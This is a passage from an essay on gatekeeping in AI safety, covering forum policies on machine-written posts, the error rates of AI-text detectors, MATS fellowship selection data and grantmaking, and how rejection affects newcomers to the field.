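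This may be realistic advice about LessWrong's readers, but following it means publishing a text that is harder to understand so that others will trust it. If LessWrong's newcomers resemble the applicants that Isley and colleagues studied, a ban would also exclude a larger share of people from abroad, even if the detector never made a mistake. It flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants, compared with 39% of domestic applicants.

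### Whether to judge the ideas alone

Some users would judge a post by its ideas, regardless of who wrote the words. One LessWrong user argued that the marked blocks require people who guide AI systems to do alignment research both to produce good research and to persuade people to read a post that looks like low-quality AI output. Those who are best at the first task may not be good at the second, especially if they have no reputation in the field. A moderator replied that models couldn't yet do such research cheaply enough, and that an expert could check a good result and write it up. The reply was about the models of early 2026, so it will need revisiting as they improve. The Alignment Journal has already adopted a more permissive policy on AI.

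Judging ideas alone would be the fairest approach if reading took no time. After the EA Forum introduced its labels, a daily reader complained of 15 to 20 new posts a day, many of them long, machine-written and from new accounts. The reader wanted to give newcomers a chance but usually found the effort wasted. Another user thought these posts did little harm because posts with low karma get little attention. But they waste the time of people who look through unpopular posts for promising newcomers, and if those people give up, good newcomers lose some of their most useful readers.

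A rule about wording also misses some errors that AI introduces. LessWrong once curated a post on solar storms whose author had used a language model for research. A commenter later showed it to an expert and reported that its plasma physics was mostly wrong. A moderator who had defended the curation conceded that the post probably contained more errors than he would have wanted. He still thought its main conclusion was sound and that critics were wrong to focus on the AI research. The March 2026 policy allows this kind of research if the author writes the text. One reader said it was more important to know whether facts and arguments had come from AI than whether the wording had.

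### How often the software rejects the wrong people

How far moderators can trust an automatic rejection depends on how many of the submitted posts are machine-written. Suppose a detector catches 95% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Here is what happens to two groups of 1,000 posts, using invented numbers:

| Machine-written posts | Correctly rejected | Human posts wrongly rejected | Share of rejections that are wrong |
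|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (60%) | 570 | 4 of 400 | 0.7% |
| 50 (5%) | 47.5 | 9.5 of 950 | 16.7% |

In general, if p is the share of posts that are machine-written, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human posts it wrongly flags, the share of rejections that are wrong is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp]

The first group could be newcomers and the second established users. People who write their own posts have a 1% chance of being wrongly rejected in either group. But a moderator should be almost certain that a rejected post from a newcomer is machine-written, and much less certain about one from an established user, because one in six rejected posts from established users was written by a human.

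Leniency also does less harm with established users, because even without any detector, only 50 of their 1,000 posts would be machine-written, compared with 600 of the newcomers' posts. For rejections of established users to be as reliable as those of newcomers, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one human post in 2,850 while still catching 95% of machine-written posts. A site would normally move toward that rate by raising the detector's threshold for established users, which would also make it miss more machine-written posts.

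LessWrong did the opposite when it extended automatic rejection to established users and lowered the threshold. It did so because applying different standards to the two groups had been unfair, and because some established users were also posting machine-written text without marking it. A single threshold gives every honest author the same risk, but the two groups' flagged posts can still be handled differently. Software could reject newcomers' flagged posts automatically and send those of established users to a moderator. In the example, the moderator would check 57 of every 1,000 posts, or about one a day at the rate LessWrong accepted posts in February 2026.

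Newcomers need a safeguard too. Only a tiny share of their rejections are mistakes, but a newcomer who is wrongly rejected may not know whom to contact and may leave. An easy way to appeal would help them more than a slightly better detector.

### What tests of Pangram have found

In 2025, a LessWrong moderator expected that the team would soon be unable to recognise machine-written text. Detection software has done better than that, at least in avoiding false accusations. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that the detector Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.11%, still far below the 1% in the example. But Pangram missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of AI-rewritten abstracts, depending on the field, and its success varied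 greatly with the version of the model that rewrote them.

With these figures, automatic rejection looks much safer. If 5% of posts are machine-written, and Pangram catches 65% of those and wrongly flags 0.02% of human ones, about 0.6% of rejections are wrong. If it wrongly flags 0.11% of human posts, the upper limit, about 3% of rejections are wrong.

A newer version, Pangram 4.1, did better on text that AI had written from scratch. In tests reported in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), it flagged none of the human documents and caught 96.7% of the fully machine-written ones. The researchers didn't score it on human ideas in AI prose, the case forum users disagree about most. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 detected only about a third of machine-written proofs, so it may miss a good deal of the machine-written theoretical work that people submit to the Alignment Forum.

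Errors also vary with the kind of text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used an open version of Pangram to estimate how many web pages contained AI text. For the years before language models were widely used, the raw share of flagged pages was substantially higher than their corrected estimate. The gap came partly from the mix of pages they sampled and partly from false flags, which matter most when little of the text is machine-written.

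The larger risk for established users comes from editing that the rules allow. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged none of a set of abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After light AI editing, it flagged 64% of them and 80% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts by established users, suppose that 95 of the 950 acceptable posts had light AI editing. If the software flagged 64% of those, it would wrongly reject about 61 posts and correctly reject 47.5. More than half of the rejections would be wrong, even if the software never flagged a post without AI editing.

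LessWrong's results may be much better than this. The study's definition of light editing may include heavier changes than LessWrong's does, and the site may use a more forgiving threshold. Nanda's four posts scored zero despite substantial AI help. But LessWrong doesn't appear to have published its threshold or the number of rejections it has reversed, so outsiders can't tell whether the software distinguishes light from substantial editing in the same way as the policy.

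The evidence is more reassuring for non-native speakers who write in English without AI. Earlier research found that detectors were biased against them, but Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero, the detector they used, wrongly flagged international applicants more often. It is less clear how well detectors handle translations. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that Pangram 4.1's documentation lists AI translations as outside its intended scope, so someone who writes a post in Portuguese and has a model translate it could get a label that the detector's makers wouldn't vouch for. Some native speakers also worry about being wrongly flagged. In *a letter to the editor*, a newcomer to LessWrong reported that detectors often flagged their formal style and frequent dashes.

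The EA Forum's labels make such mistakes less harmful, because people can still read a wrongly labelled post. The forum also uses broad bands so that it doesn't depend on exact scores, and it set their boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. The labels can still mislead readers who take "Mostly AI-written" as a measurement of how many words a machine wrote, when it is a detector's estimate. Many people will skip a post because of that label.

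Asking a person to check the software's decision helps only if that person has better evidence. Admissions officers in the study by Isley and colleagues would have identified a machine-written essay about 70% of the time if shown it alongside a human one. LessWrong's moderators have far more practice, but they would also do better with an early draft or a record of how the text developed. LessWrong's new text editor periodically saves earlier versions of a post, and authors who write elsewhere could keep their drafts, as Shlegeris did.

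## How fellowships and funders choose people

When a fellowship accepts the wrong person, it loses much more than the few minutes readers lose when a forum accepts a weak post, and somebody else goes without the place. The MATS fellowship offered each of its summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and meals, according to its guide for applicants (MATS, 2026). It also promised them at least an hour a week with an experienced researcher for up to 12 weeks.

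MATS stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. Its fellows work full time, mostly in Berkeley, in groups called streams. One or more mentors lead each stream. Many mentors work at companies such as Anthropic or nonprofits such as Redwood Research. According to MATS, the summer 2026 cohort was its largest yet, with 120 places and 100 mentors.

### Choosing the mentors

MATS chooses the mentors who will supervise fellows before it admits any fellows. Filan's *MATS mentor selection* describes the process for winter 2024–25. To help choose mentors, MATS listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. They worked at safety nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks and grantmaking organisations. The advisers rated the mentor applicants, and MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged at least 7 out of 10. It also accepted some who scored between 5 and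 7, to broaden the range of research and offset any bias among the advisers.

MATS calls its selection process a "chain of trust" because it picks the advisers, who pick the mentors, who pick the fellows. This lets a small staff run a programme without being expert in every branch of the field. But outsiders have to trust MATS's choice of advisers, whose names it initially kept private so that they could be candid. MATS named some of the advisers after a reader objected that their job categories weren't enough to judge the process.

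MATS had no shortage of researchers willing to mentor in winter 2024–25. That season, 87 applied and together asked for 223 fellows, but MATS expected to admit only 80. The limits were how many fellows MATS could support and how many of the would-be mentors its advisers rated highly. The following summer, 115 researchers applied and MATS ran the programme with 57 mentors, according to its *Summer 2025*. People in the field still usually describe mentors as the scarce resource, as Ryan Kidd, MATS's chief executive, did in a comment on Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 such programmes.

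### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

MATS streams used to review their own applicants. In summer 2026, MATS scored everyone centrally first, and an analysis that May used records from five cohorts to examine how well this had worked. The analysis has no named author, but it is almost certainly by MATS (2026), because it uses application files and mentor evaluations that only MATS would hold, and the scoring system is called "our composite" on one page.

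Selection had three stages:

1. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose broad research tracks. A language model screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard.
2. A language model graded the remaining applications against written criteria, and the highest scorers advanced.
3. Applicants chose particular streams. Mentors reviewed them, often with interviews or work tests, and ranked the people they wanted.

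For the empirical track, which attracted about three-quarters of applicants, the formula at the second stage was:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering made up 50% of the technical mark, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS multiplied an applicant's research mark by 0.6 if their research experience was far from the streams' work. This would lower the total mark by 20% for an applicant with equal marks in everything. According to MATS's *Are the composite weights right?*, MATS chose the weights by judgement, but weights fitted to mentors' choices would have predicted those choices only slightly better.

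MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these numbers:

| Point reached | Applicants | Share of all applicants | Share of previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Got a test, an interview or a ranking | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
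| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

The other 63 ranked applicants went on a waiting list. The figures in the middle of the table are less certain than those at either end, because another page of the analysis gives a different count for the mentors' stage, 1,059 people.

By these figures, 1,399 people, about two-thirds of those who got no offer, were out of consideration before any mentor reviewed them, mostly because of scores a language model gave them. Applicants may not use language models to write their applications unless a particular test allows it. MATS ran applications through Pangram, the AI-text detector that the EA Forum uses for its labels. The May analysis found that applications with more machine-written text were implicitly at a disadvantage, and recommended a clearer policy.

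The model also recommended which applicants each stream should advance or reject. Only about 3% of its "advance" recommendations led to a ranking, but streams almost never ranked anyone it had recommended rejecting. That pattern may overstate the model's accuracy, because some mentors may have followed its recommendations, which the streams saw before deciding, according to MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*

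### A mentor who ran his own trial

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, selects fellows separately. For summer 2026, he planned to take about 32 applicants into a five-week online programme and then choose some of them for the full fellowship, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025).

Twenty-three of Nanda's trainees also went through MATS's central scoring. At least one stream, in most cases probably Nanda's, ranked 5 of the 9 who passed the second stage (56%) and 8 of the 14 who failed it (57%). So among people a mentor had already watched at work, the central score barely predicted whom mentors would want.

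MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* concludes that the score correctly identified the 14 people as below the bar, but this is circular because the score itself set the bar. The analysis does acknowledge that Nanda may value something the formula leaves out. With so few people, the two groups could really differ a good deal, but eight people the formula would have excluded got onto a mentor's list.

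The same page compares these trainees with 892 other applicants who failed the second stage and received no ranking from any stream. The comparison is weak evidence about those applicants' ability, because hardly any mentors had a chance to consider them.

### Matching, and staying on

Applicants who reached the third stage could rank their preferred streams. Of the 108 who accepted offers, 40 (37%) joined their first choice and 66 (61%) joined one of their top three, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*. Excluding the 18 who submitted no ranking, the top-three figure is 73%. These figures cover only people who got in, so they leave out anyone whose preferred mentors all rejected them. According to MATS, the matching process for the winter 2027 cohort combined mentors' and applicants' rankings.

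After the main programme, MATS fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS bases its decision on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work, in which the fellow and the reviewer don't know each other's identity. The review gives fellows some protection against a mentor's partiality.

MATS says it accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for extensions in recent cohorts, and it says in its guide for applicants that about 75% of all fellows continue. If both figures describe the same cohorts, about 94% of fellows apply. Most people who pass the initial selection can therefore expect up to 15 months of support, so that selection matters more than the programme's 12-week length suggests.

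### What predicted mentors' choices

MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* mostly uses AUC to measure prediction. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen one whom no stream ranked. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The central score's AUC was 0.82 across the empirical track but only 0.68 among people whom mentors reviewed. The lower figure is fairer because the score had removed most low scorers before mentors could choose them, which makes its predictions look better in the full pool.

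MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that references from inside the field predicted ranking better than other types. Streams ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of those without one. They ranked 4.4% of applicants with a referee in another industry, which was below average.

Returning applicants also did well, with streams ranking 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. In the empirical track, mentors seem to have widened the gap at least as much as the central score did. About 49% of returning applicants reached the mentors' stage, against 31% of first-timers, or 1.6 times the rate. Mentors then ranked 25.9% of the returning applicants who reached them and 14.6% of the first-timers, or 1.8 times the rate. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, which reports these figures,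 nonetheless attributes most of the gap to the early stages.

This may be because people improve between attempts, learn how to fill in the form, or reapply only if they came close the first time. MATS asked whether people had applied before but not when, so it couldn't separate these explanations. It recommended recording in future which cohort people had previously applied to and the result. In any case, the figures support MATS in encouraging people to try again.

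Mentors in interpretability streams put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skills, while those in streams on controlling AI systems favoured software engineering and soft skills. A single formula compromises between these preferences, so MATS suggested giving each group of streams its own advisory score.

### What predicted good work

Mentors can prefer an applicant who then does poorly, so MATS also compared application data with the ratings mentors gave fellows during the programme. The summer 2026 cohort had not been rated by then, so the comparison covers earlier cohorts, and nobody can yet say whether using the central score leads to better researchers being chosen.

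Scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, predicted admission fairly well in three successive cohorts but did not predict later ratings at all, according to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports a similar pattern for references from the field in the one cohort with data. Fellows who had such a referee averaged 7.65 out of 10 and the rest 7.31, but having one had no additional predictive value once MATS took its reviewers' scores into account.

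| Signal | Mentors' choice of applicants | Ratings of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Coding test | AUC of 0.70 to 0.78 | Correlation of −0.18 to +0.02 |
| Referee at an AI safety organisation | 19.6% ranked, against 7.2% | 7.65 against 7.31, with nothing added to reviewers' scores |
| Central score, summer 2026 | AUC of 0.68 among those whom mentors reviewed | No data yet |

Combined, the application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* summarises this as less than 25%, although two of the three figures are higher. The three figures probably overstate how well MATS could predict ratings for a new cohort. For the third cohort, MATS had roughly nine pieces of information about each of 55 fellows, and a model with that much data would explain about 17% of the variation by chance.

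The ratings are a rough measure. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities but tended to give similar marks for all of them, which suggests they were mostly recording an overall impression. They were also rating people they had chosen themselves. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 over four cohorts, and a partial move to central review in the last cohort made no visible difference.

Publications are a more independent outcome. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for models predicting whether a fellow went on to publish. Reviewers' scores for an applicant's publication record contributed most to the predictions in the two latest cohorts. But MATS tested the models on the same small groups it had fitted them to, which makes the predictions look better than they are. People who have published before may also be likely to publish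 again whether or not they are better safety researchers.

### Why a useful test can look useless

All these comparisons are limited because MATS knows how well its fellows did, but not how well the people it rejected would have done. If nearly everyone it admits has a good test score, the small differences among their scores may not predict much, even if the test was useful for choosing them. Statisticians call this range restriction.

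Suppose ten people take a test, join a programme and receive a rank for their work, where 10 is best:

| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Later work | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

The correlation between test scores and work quality is 0.90, so the test is excellent. If the programme admits only the four highest scorers, G to J, it also gets the four best workers. But the correlation among those four is exactly zero, so an organiser who saw only their results might scrap the test.

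This example is deliberately extreme. In general, if a test correlates r with performance among all applicants, and the spread of scores among those admitted is u times the spread in the whole pool, the correlation among those admitted is about

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If scores follow a bell curve and a programme takes the top 10% of applicants, the standard deviation of scores among fellows is about 0.41 times that among all applicants. A respectable correlation of 0.40 between scores and later performance across all applicants then falls to 0.18 among fellows. With 70 fellows, chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.2 in either direction, so data from a single cohort could hardly distinguish 0.18 from zero.

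Across MATS's three cohorts, 198 fellows have both a coding score and a rating. The average correlation between the two is about −0.09, with a plausible range of −0.23 to 0.05. That range excludes 0.18, the correlation the calculation gives for a test with an unrestricted correlation of 0.40. MATS also selected on more than the coding test, so its scores were less restricted than in the calculation. This simple kind of range restriction would therefore not hide a test that good.

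Anyone who got in with a poor coding score probably impressed MATS in some other way, perhaps with excellent research, so low scorers among the fellows would have strengths that low scorers in the applicant pool lacked. This can pull the correlation down to zero or below. The results are therefore good evidence that MATS gains little by ranking strong applicants by their coding scores, but much weaker evidence that it could admit people who code badly.

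The May analysis recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. It doesn't mention range restriction when discussing those three cohorts, though it does elsewhere. Eighty-seven applicants in 2026 took a five-hour test that Anthropic and OpenAI researchers used for their joint stream, and the central score had almost no correlation (0.05) with their results. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* points out that all 87 had already passed several filters and that the correlation in the whole pool would probably be higher. The same reasoning should apply to CodeSignal. MATS still gave some empirical applicants a coding assessment of three to five hours in the winter 2027 round.

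Admitting a larger share of applicants can reduce the problem. In *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, McCurdy and Woodside reported that a Yale University student group's interview scores didn't predict how people did in its introductory effective altruism fellowship. The group admitted most of the 22 people it interviewed in its spring rounds, so range restriction is a weaker explanation for those rounds. But applicants had to complete a form, do some reading and attend an interview before they got a score, which may already have filtered out the least committed.

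A programme could also track what happens to the applicants it rejects. None of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters audited had published a comparison of accepted and rejected applicants, although all of them score applicants and keep their contact details. Thomas-Walters proposes using public information about later jobs and papers to compare people just above the admission cut-off with people just below it. Kidd objected to a different proposal, admitting some applicants at random, because weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time and the results would take 6 to 18 months. As Thomas-Walters replied, neither objection applies to a study of past applicants.

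### Choosing people whom somebody already knows

Since written applications predict so little, it is reasonable to ask someone who has worked with the applicant. That person can give a reference in minutes, and it may draw on months of observation. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across the field. Experience of working directly with a candidate, or a reference from a trusted colleague, mattered more to them than credentials, interviews or even publications. Safety organisations have few senior people to supervise juniors, so they feel they can't risk a bad hire.

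It also matters who the referee is. One complaint in the interviews was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". A researcher known to the employer has a reputation to protect and can compare the candidate with others in the field.

Letting mentors choose also has a practical advantage, because MATS doesn't pay them and, according to Kidd, the best ones would not work with people they didn't want. Kidd describes mentors, not fellows, as MATS' "main client".

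Personal judgement is still fallible, especially early on. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* argues that applications, senior researchers' first impressions and work trials can all mislead, even when everyone acts in good faith. In one case Thomas-Walters describes, a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers changed over time with a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. One of the two who turned out strongest had initially seemed below average. This is a reason to trust a long collaboration over a brief meeting, but newcomers rarely get to collaborate for long until somebody has admitted them.

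The main objection to references is that they favour people who already have connections. Applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation made up 11% of all applicants for summer 2026, but 26% of those whom streams ranked. Some of this advantage must reflect real experience, since a person who has worked at such an organisation has probably learned something there. But admission also creates connections. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that in a voluntary survey of 123 alumni, people most often credited MATS with giving them contacts and a stronger CV, rather than with teaching them skills directly. If the next employer or funder also relies on references, a small initial difference between two applicants can grow into a large one.

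MATS recommends relying less on the coding test, eventually not at all, because it predicted selection but not performance. Yet it also recommends showing mentors more prominently which applicants have a referee in the field, although by its own figures this didn't help predict performance beyond what reviewers had already captured. Highlighting it could give connected applicants credit twice. Range restriction may have hidden the value of references, but it may also have hidden the value of the coding test, so MATS should make the same allowance for both.

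Applicants may also do better if they share the field's priorities. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that the program asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and gave them up to 100 points for matching a reference order. The May analysis calls this an easy and effective screen but warns against trusting it blindly. It can identify people who know nothing about the field, but it can't distinguish them from people who know the usual ranking and have good reasons to reject it.

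Trials can give outsiders the kind of evidence that insiders have. Some of the organisations that MATS interviewed wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Nanda's similar five-week programme apparently found people it would have missed by relying on the central score. The Alignment Forum's administrators rejected trials partly because unsuccessful candidates would be disappointed. Trials do have this drawback, but applicants to Nanda's programme knew from the announcement that only some would continue. Another suggestion from the interviews was for mentors to assess every fellow on the same form, so that employers could compare references from less famous mentors with others.

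### Acceptance rates

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Among applicants who completed every stage, the summer 2025 rate was about 7%. The rate for summer 2026 was 5.7%, within the 4–7% range that MATS gives prospective applicants.

Few comparable programmes seem to publish an acceptance rate. The Yale group admitted about 15 of the 37 to 40 people it interviewed in its busiest rounds, or around 40%, but this was for an introductory student course. SPAR, a research programme that people can join remotely and part time, recently took about 300 people, roughly three times as many as MATS. It pays no stipend, so each extra place costs much less.

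An acceptance rate can fall because applying gets easier, not only because standards rise. MATS shortened its application form for summer 2026, and most people needed only one or two hours to complete it. Still, strong applicants seem to outnumber places. When the rate was still about 15%, Kidd wrote that many of the applicants MATS rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety.

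### Grantmakers as a second gate

A researcher outside a fellowship needs a job or a grant to continue. Grantmakers decide who can work independently and which new organisations can hire. They also influence admission to fellowships. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy help fund MATS, and some of the advisers who rated its mentors worked at grantmaking organisations.

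The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has an open route for newcomers. Its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, published when it was still called Open Philanthropy, invited both individuals and organisations to apply at any time. But people with small and speculative projects usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund. From 2017 the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000, according to EA Funds, the part of the Centre for Effective Altruism that ran it.

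EA Funds closed an earlier fund in August 2026 and opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place. The new fund accepts applications at any time from individuals, new organisations and existing ones with new projects. Grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

The two funds differ most in who makes the decisions. The old fund relied on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations and made grants on the side. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that it did this to get better judgement. He doubted that full-time grantmaking lets people develop deep views about the field. The managers also thought their other work was more valuable.

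The new fund has a full-time team under Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. EA Funds expects a dedicated team to answer applicants faster and more reliably. A late answer can amount to a rejection for applicants without savings, because they may have to take another job. The full-time team may therefore lose fewer of these applicants, although the part-time specialists may have been better at recognising unusual ideas.

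Parikh gave another reason, unrelated to applicants' quality. Grants to individuals and companies, and for work close to policy, could create legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Parikh had increasingly avoided considering grants that the charity would find hard to handle. The new fund belongs to the same charity, but Parikh says such grants remain within the fund's scope and that EA Funds is working on easier procedures.

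The old managers kept control of up to three-quarters of the remaining money and planned to distribute it mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, Lightcone's funding platform. Habryka was one of those managers, so Lightcone waived its fees on the money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The rest of the balance went to the new fund, which started with about $1 million.

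On Lightcone Commons, evaluators rank projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much they are giving away, so funders with $6 million and $2 million to give would pay $75,000 and $25,000 towards a $100,000 project. An unusual applicant may need to convince only one evaluator a funder trusts, rather than most of a committee. But the applicant still depends on Lightcone's choice of evaluators, some of whom it recruits from its own contacts.

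The Transformative AI Fund is meant to preserve a place where people can apply without an introduction. EA Funds argues that open applications will also lead it to projects it wouldn't have thought to ask for. It has promised quarterly reports on what it funds and why, the first due before the end of 2026. If those reports include how many people applied and how long they waited, outsiders can judge whether the fund is as open as intended.

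Donors, too, have advisers who decide which funds to recommend, such as the charity Giving What We Can. It had relied on the Long-Term Future Fund but decided that its assessment of that fund didn't carry over to the new Risks and Resilience Fund, which has a different team and scope. It plans to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Until then it lists the fund on its donation platform without recommending it.

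## What rejection does to newcomers

MATS made 126 offers for summer 2026, and 2,077 applicants did not receive one. Some of them will work on AI safety anyway, and others would have lost interest even if they had been accepted. Gatekeeping changes who is in the field only if it changes what such applicants do next.

Rejection could affect newcomers in four ways. They may give up after being rejected, or never apply because they expect to be rejected. They may get in, or get a post published, and then leave because of how others treat them. Or they may stay and change their work to suit whoever is judging it. For AI safety, the evidence is mostly personal accounts and a few sets of application figures. Researchers have studied newcomers to Wikipedia much more carefully, including through a randomised experiment.

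### Giving up

A clinical psychologist interviewed 14 people who were fairly new to AI safety. Many had applied for numerous fellowships and jobs, but only two had financially stable work in the field. One interviewee knew a couple of talented people who had lost interest because of such difficulties and moved on to other subjects. The interviewer found most participants through an alignment Slack group and told them the interviews were about their problems, so contented newcomers were probably underrepresented. The interviews also didn't include people who had already left the field.

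Reapplications to MATS are a rough measure of persistence. MATS reports that 569 applicants for summer 2026 (about 26%) said they had applied before. The four previous rounds drew 4,812 completed applications, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, though some people applied more than once. Most of the people MATS had rejected therefore didn't try again that summer. They may have given up, or they may have found a job or joined another fellowship.

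Accounts of persistence mostly come from people who eventually succeeded, since those who gave up have no such story to tell. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* is by an applicant from South Africa who was rejected by several fellowships before getting into MATS, and who later gave a spotlight talk at the MATS symposium with a co-author. In a 2024 survey by MATS, one former fellow had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and was starting to doubt that they would make a difference.

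The organisers of the Yale student fellowship knew of perhaps three rejected applicants who became involved anyway, according to *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*. Rejection may have put the others off, but they may also have been less interested to begin with, or the organisers may have lost touch with them.

*The Cost of a Closed Loop*, a pseudonymous account from 2026, describes leaving in more detail. Its writer designs AI products for a living. She entered the field through a hackathon for animal advocates working on AI, then joined a fellowship and built a product that people asked her to speak about. One organisation rejected her from its programmes three times in nine months, but used her product in its fundraising material. It also suggested that she volunteer as a graphic designer on a project it supported, although that isn't her job. Elsewhere, the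 organisers of an introductory course turned her down for the technical version and advised her to take the non-technical one, then rejected her from that two days later.

Readers have only her side of this. She doesn't name the organisations, and she hasn't seen the applications of the men she thinks overtook her. But her account shows why people who leave a community should be counted separately from people who leave the field. She has decided to work outside the effective altruism network, but she is still working on AI and animals, so the cause may have lost very little when the organisation lost her as a contributor. A responsible-design programme accepted her, and an award is paying for her next project.

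### Never applying

People who never apply leave no record, so the best available clue about them is the make-up of those who do. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives figures by gender for four rounds. "Passed" means the applicant got an offer or a place on the waiting list, though MATS had to approximate this for the first two rounds.

| Round | Women's share of applicants | Men who passed | Women who passed |
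|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| Summer 2025 | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| Summer 2026 | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Across the four rounds combined, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women passed, so most of the gender imbalance among those who passed was already present among applicants. The selection could still have been unfair. If women apply only when they are very sure of themselves, the women who apply may be stronger on average, and similar pass rates would then mean that MATS was underrating them. The gender figures for summer 2026 also cover only 1,373 of about 2,200 applicants.

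The designer blames referrals and a habit of judging men on promise and women on results. She counted two women among the 12 fellows in a programme that had rejected her, and two among the 31 technical staff at a company that turned her down without an interview. The first count is weak evidence of bias. If 31% of applicants were women, as at MATS, and gender played no part in selection, a group of 12 would include two women or fewer almost a quarter of the time. A group of 31 would include so few only about once in 900 times. But the company's applicants may have been more heavily male than MATS's, in which case the imbalance again arose before anyone read an application.

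Geography probably discourages some people too. Almost all the psychologist's interviewees outside the United States and Britain said nobody nearby shared their interest, and several thought a career in AI safety would require them to move. MATS does not appear to have published pass rates by country. Its figures on career stage are hard to use because some of the data is probably missing. The share of applicants with doctorates seems to fall from 28% to 8% in a single round, but the categories for that round add up to only 75%.

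### A poor reception

In the discussion of the April 2023 essay on LessWrong's standards, a newcomer described being shocked by the downvotes and criticism their first posts received. They accepted that the posts hadn't been good enough, but would have preferred a clear rejection with some friendly advice to slowly accumulating bad scores. This is an argument for first-post review, which would have excluded the newcomer. But it comes from someone who stayed and wrote the moderators a long, grateful comment. A moderator asked whether other new users agreed, but none appears to have answered.

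Silence can be worse for newcomers than rejection. A doctoral student who applied three times to join the Alignment Forum accepted its high bar and complained mainly that nobody had replied. A designer who asked a programme for feedback on her rejection got an email that asked when she could start and explained neither decision.

Newcomers can feel rejected even after being admitted to a programme. One former fellow told MATS that the programme had been slightly negative overall because it made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community. It had slowed their involvement, though they wondered whether it was useful to learn that they didn't fit in.

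### Changing the work to get through

A filter should change people's work to some extent. If a moderator's note leads an author to put the main point first, everyone benefits. Filtering becomes a problem when people can't tell what the judges want, or when they learn to imitate the signs of good work without the substance.

One author tried to publish a LessWrong post about a way to measure AI alignment. The author reports being told first that it was too simple and then, after adding detail, that it was too complex. A moderator said they hadn't read it closely enough to judge it, but didn't expect to approve any version of it as a first post. The author saw no point in writing about something else just to unlock the account, tried again in an open thread, and got banned.

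The rejection may well have been correct. When the author took the complaint to the EA Forum, a reader found the post scattered and very hard to follow. The author thanked the reader and said that feedback like this would have led to a simpler draft. A one-sentence explanation with the rejection might have saved everyone a good deal of time.

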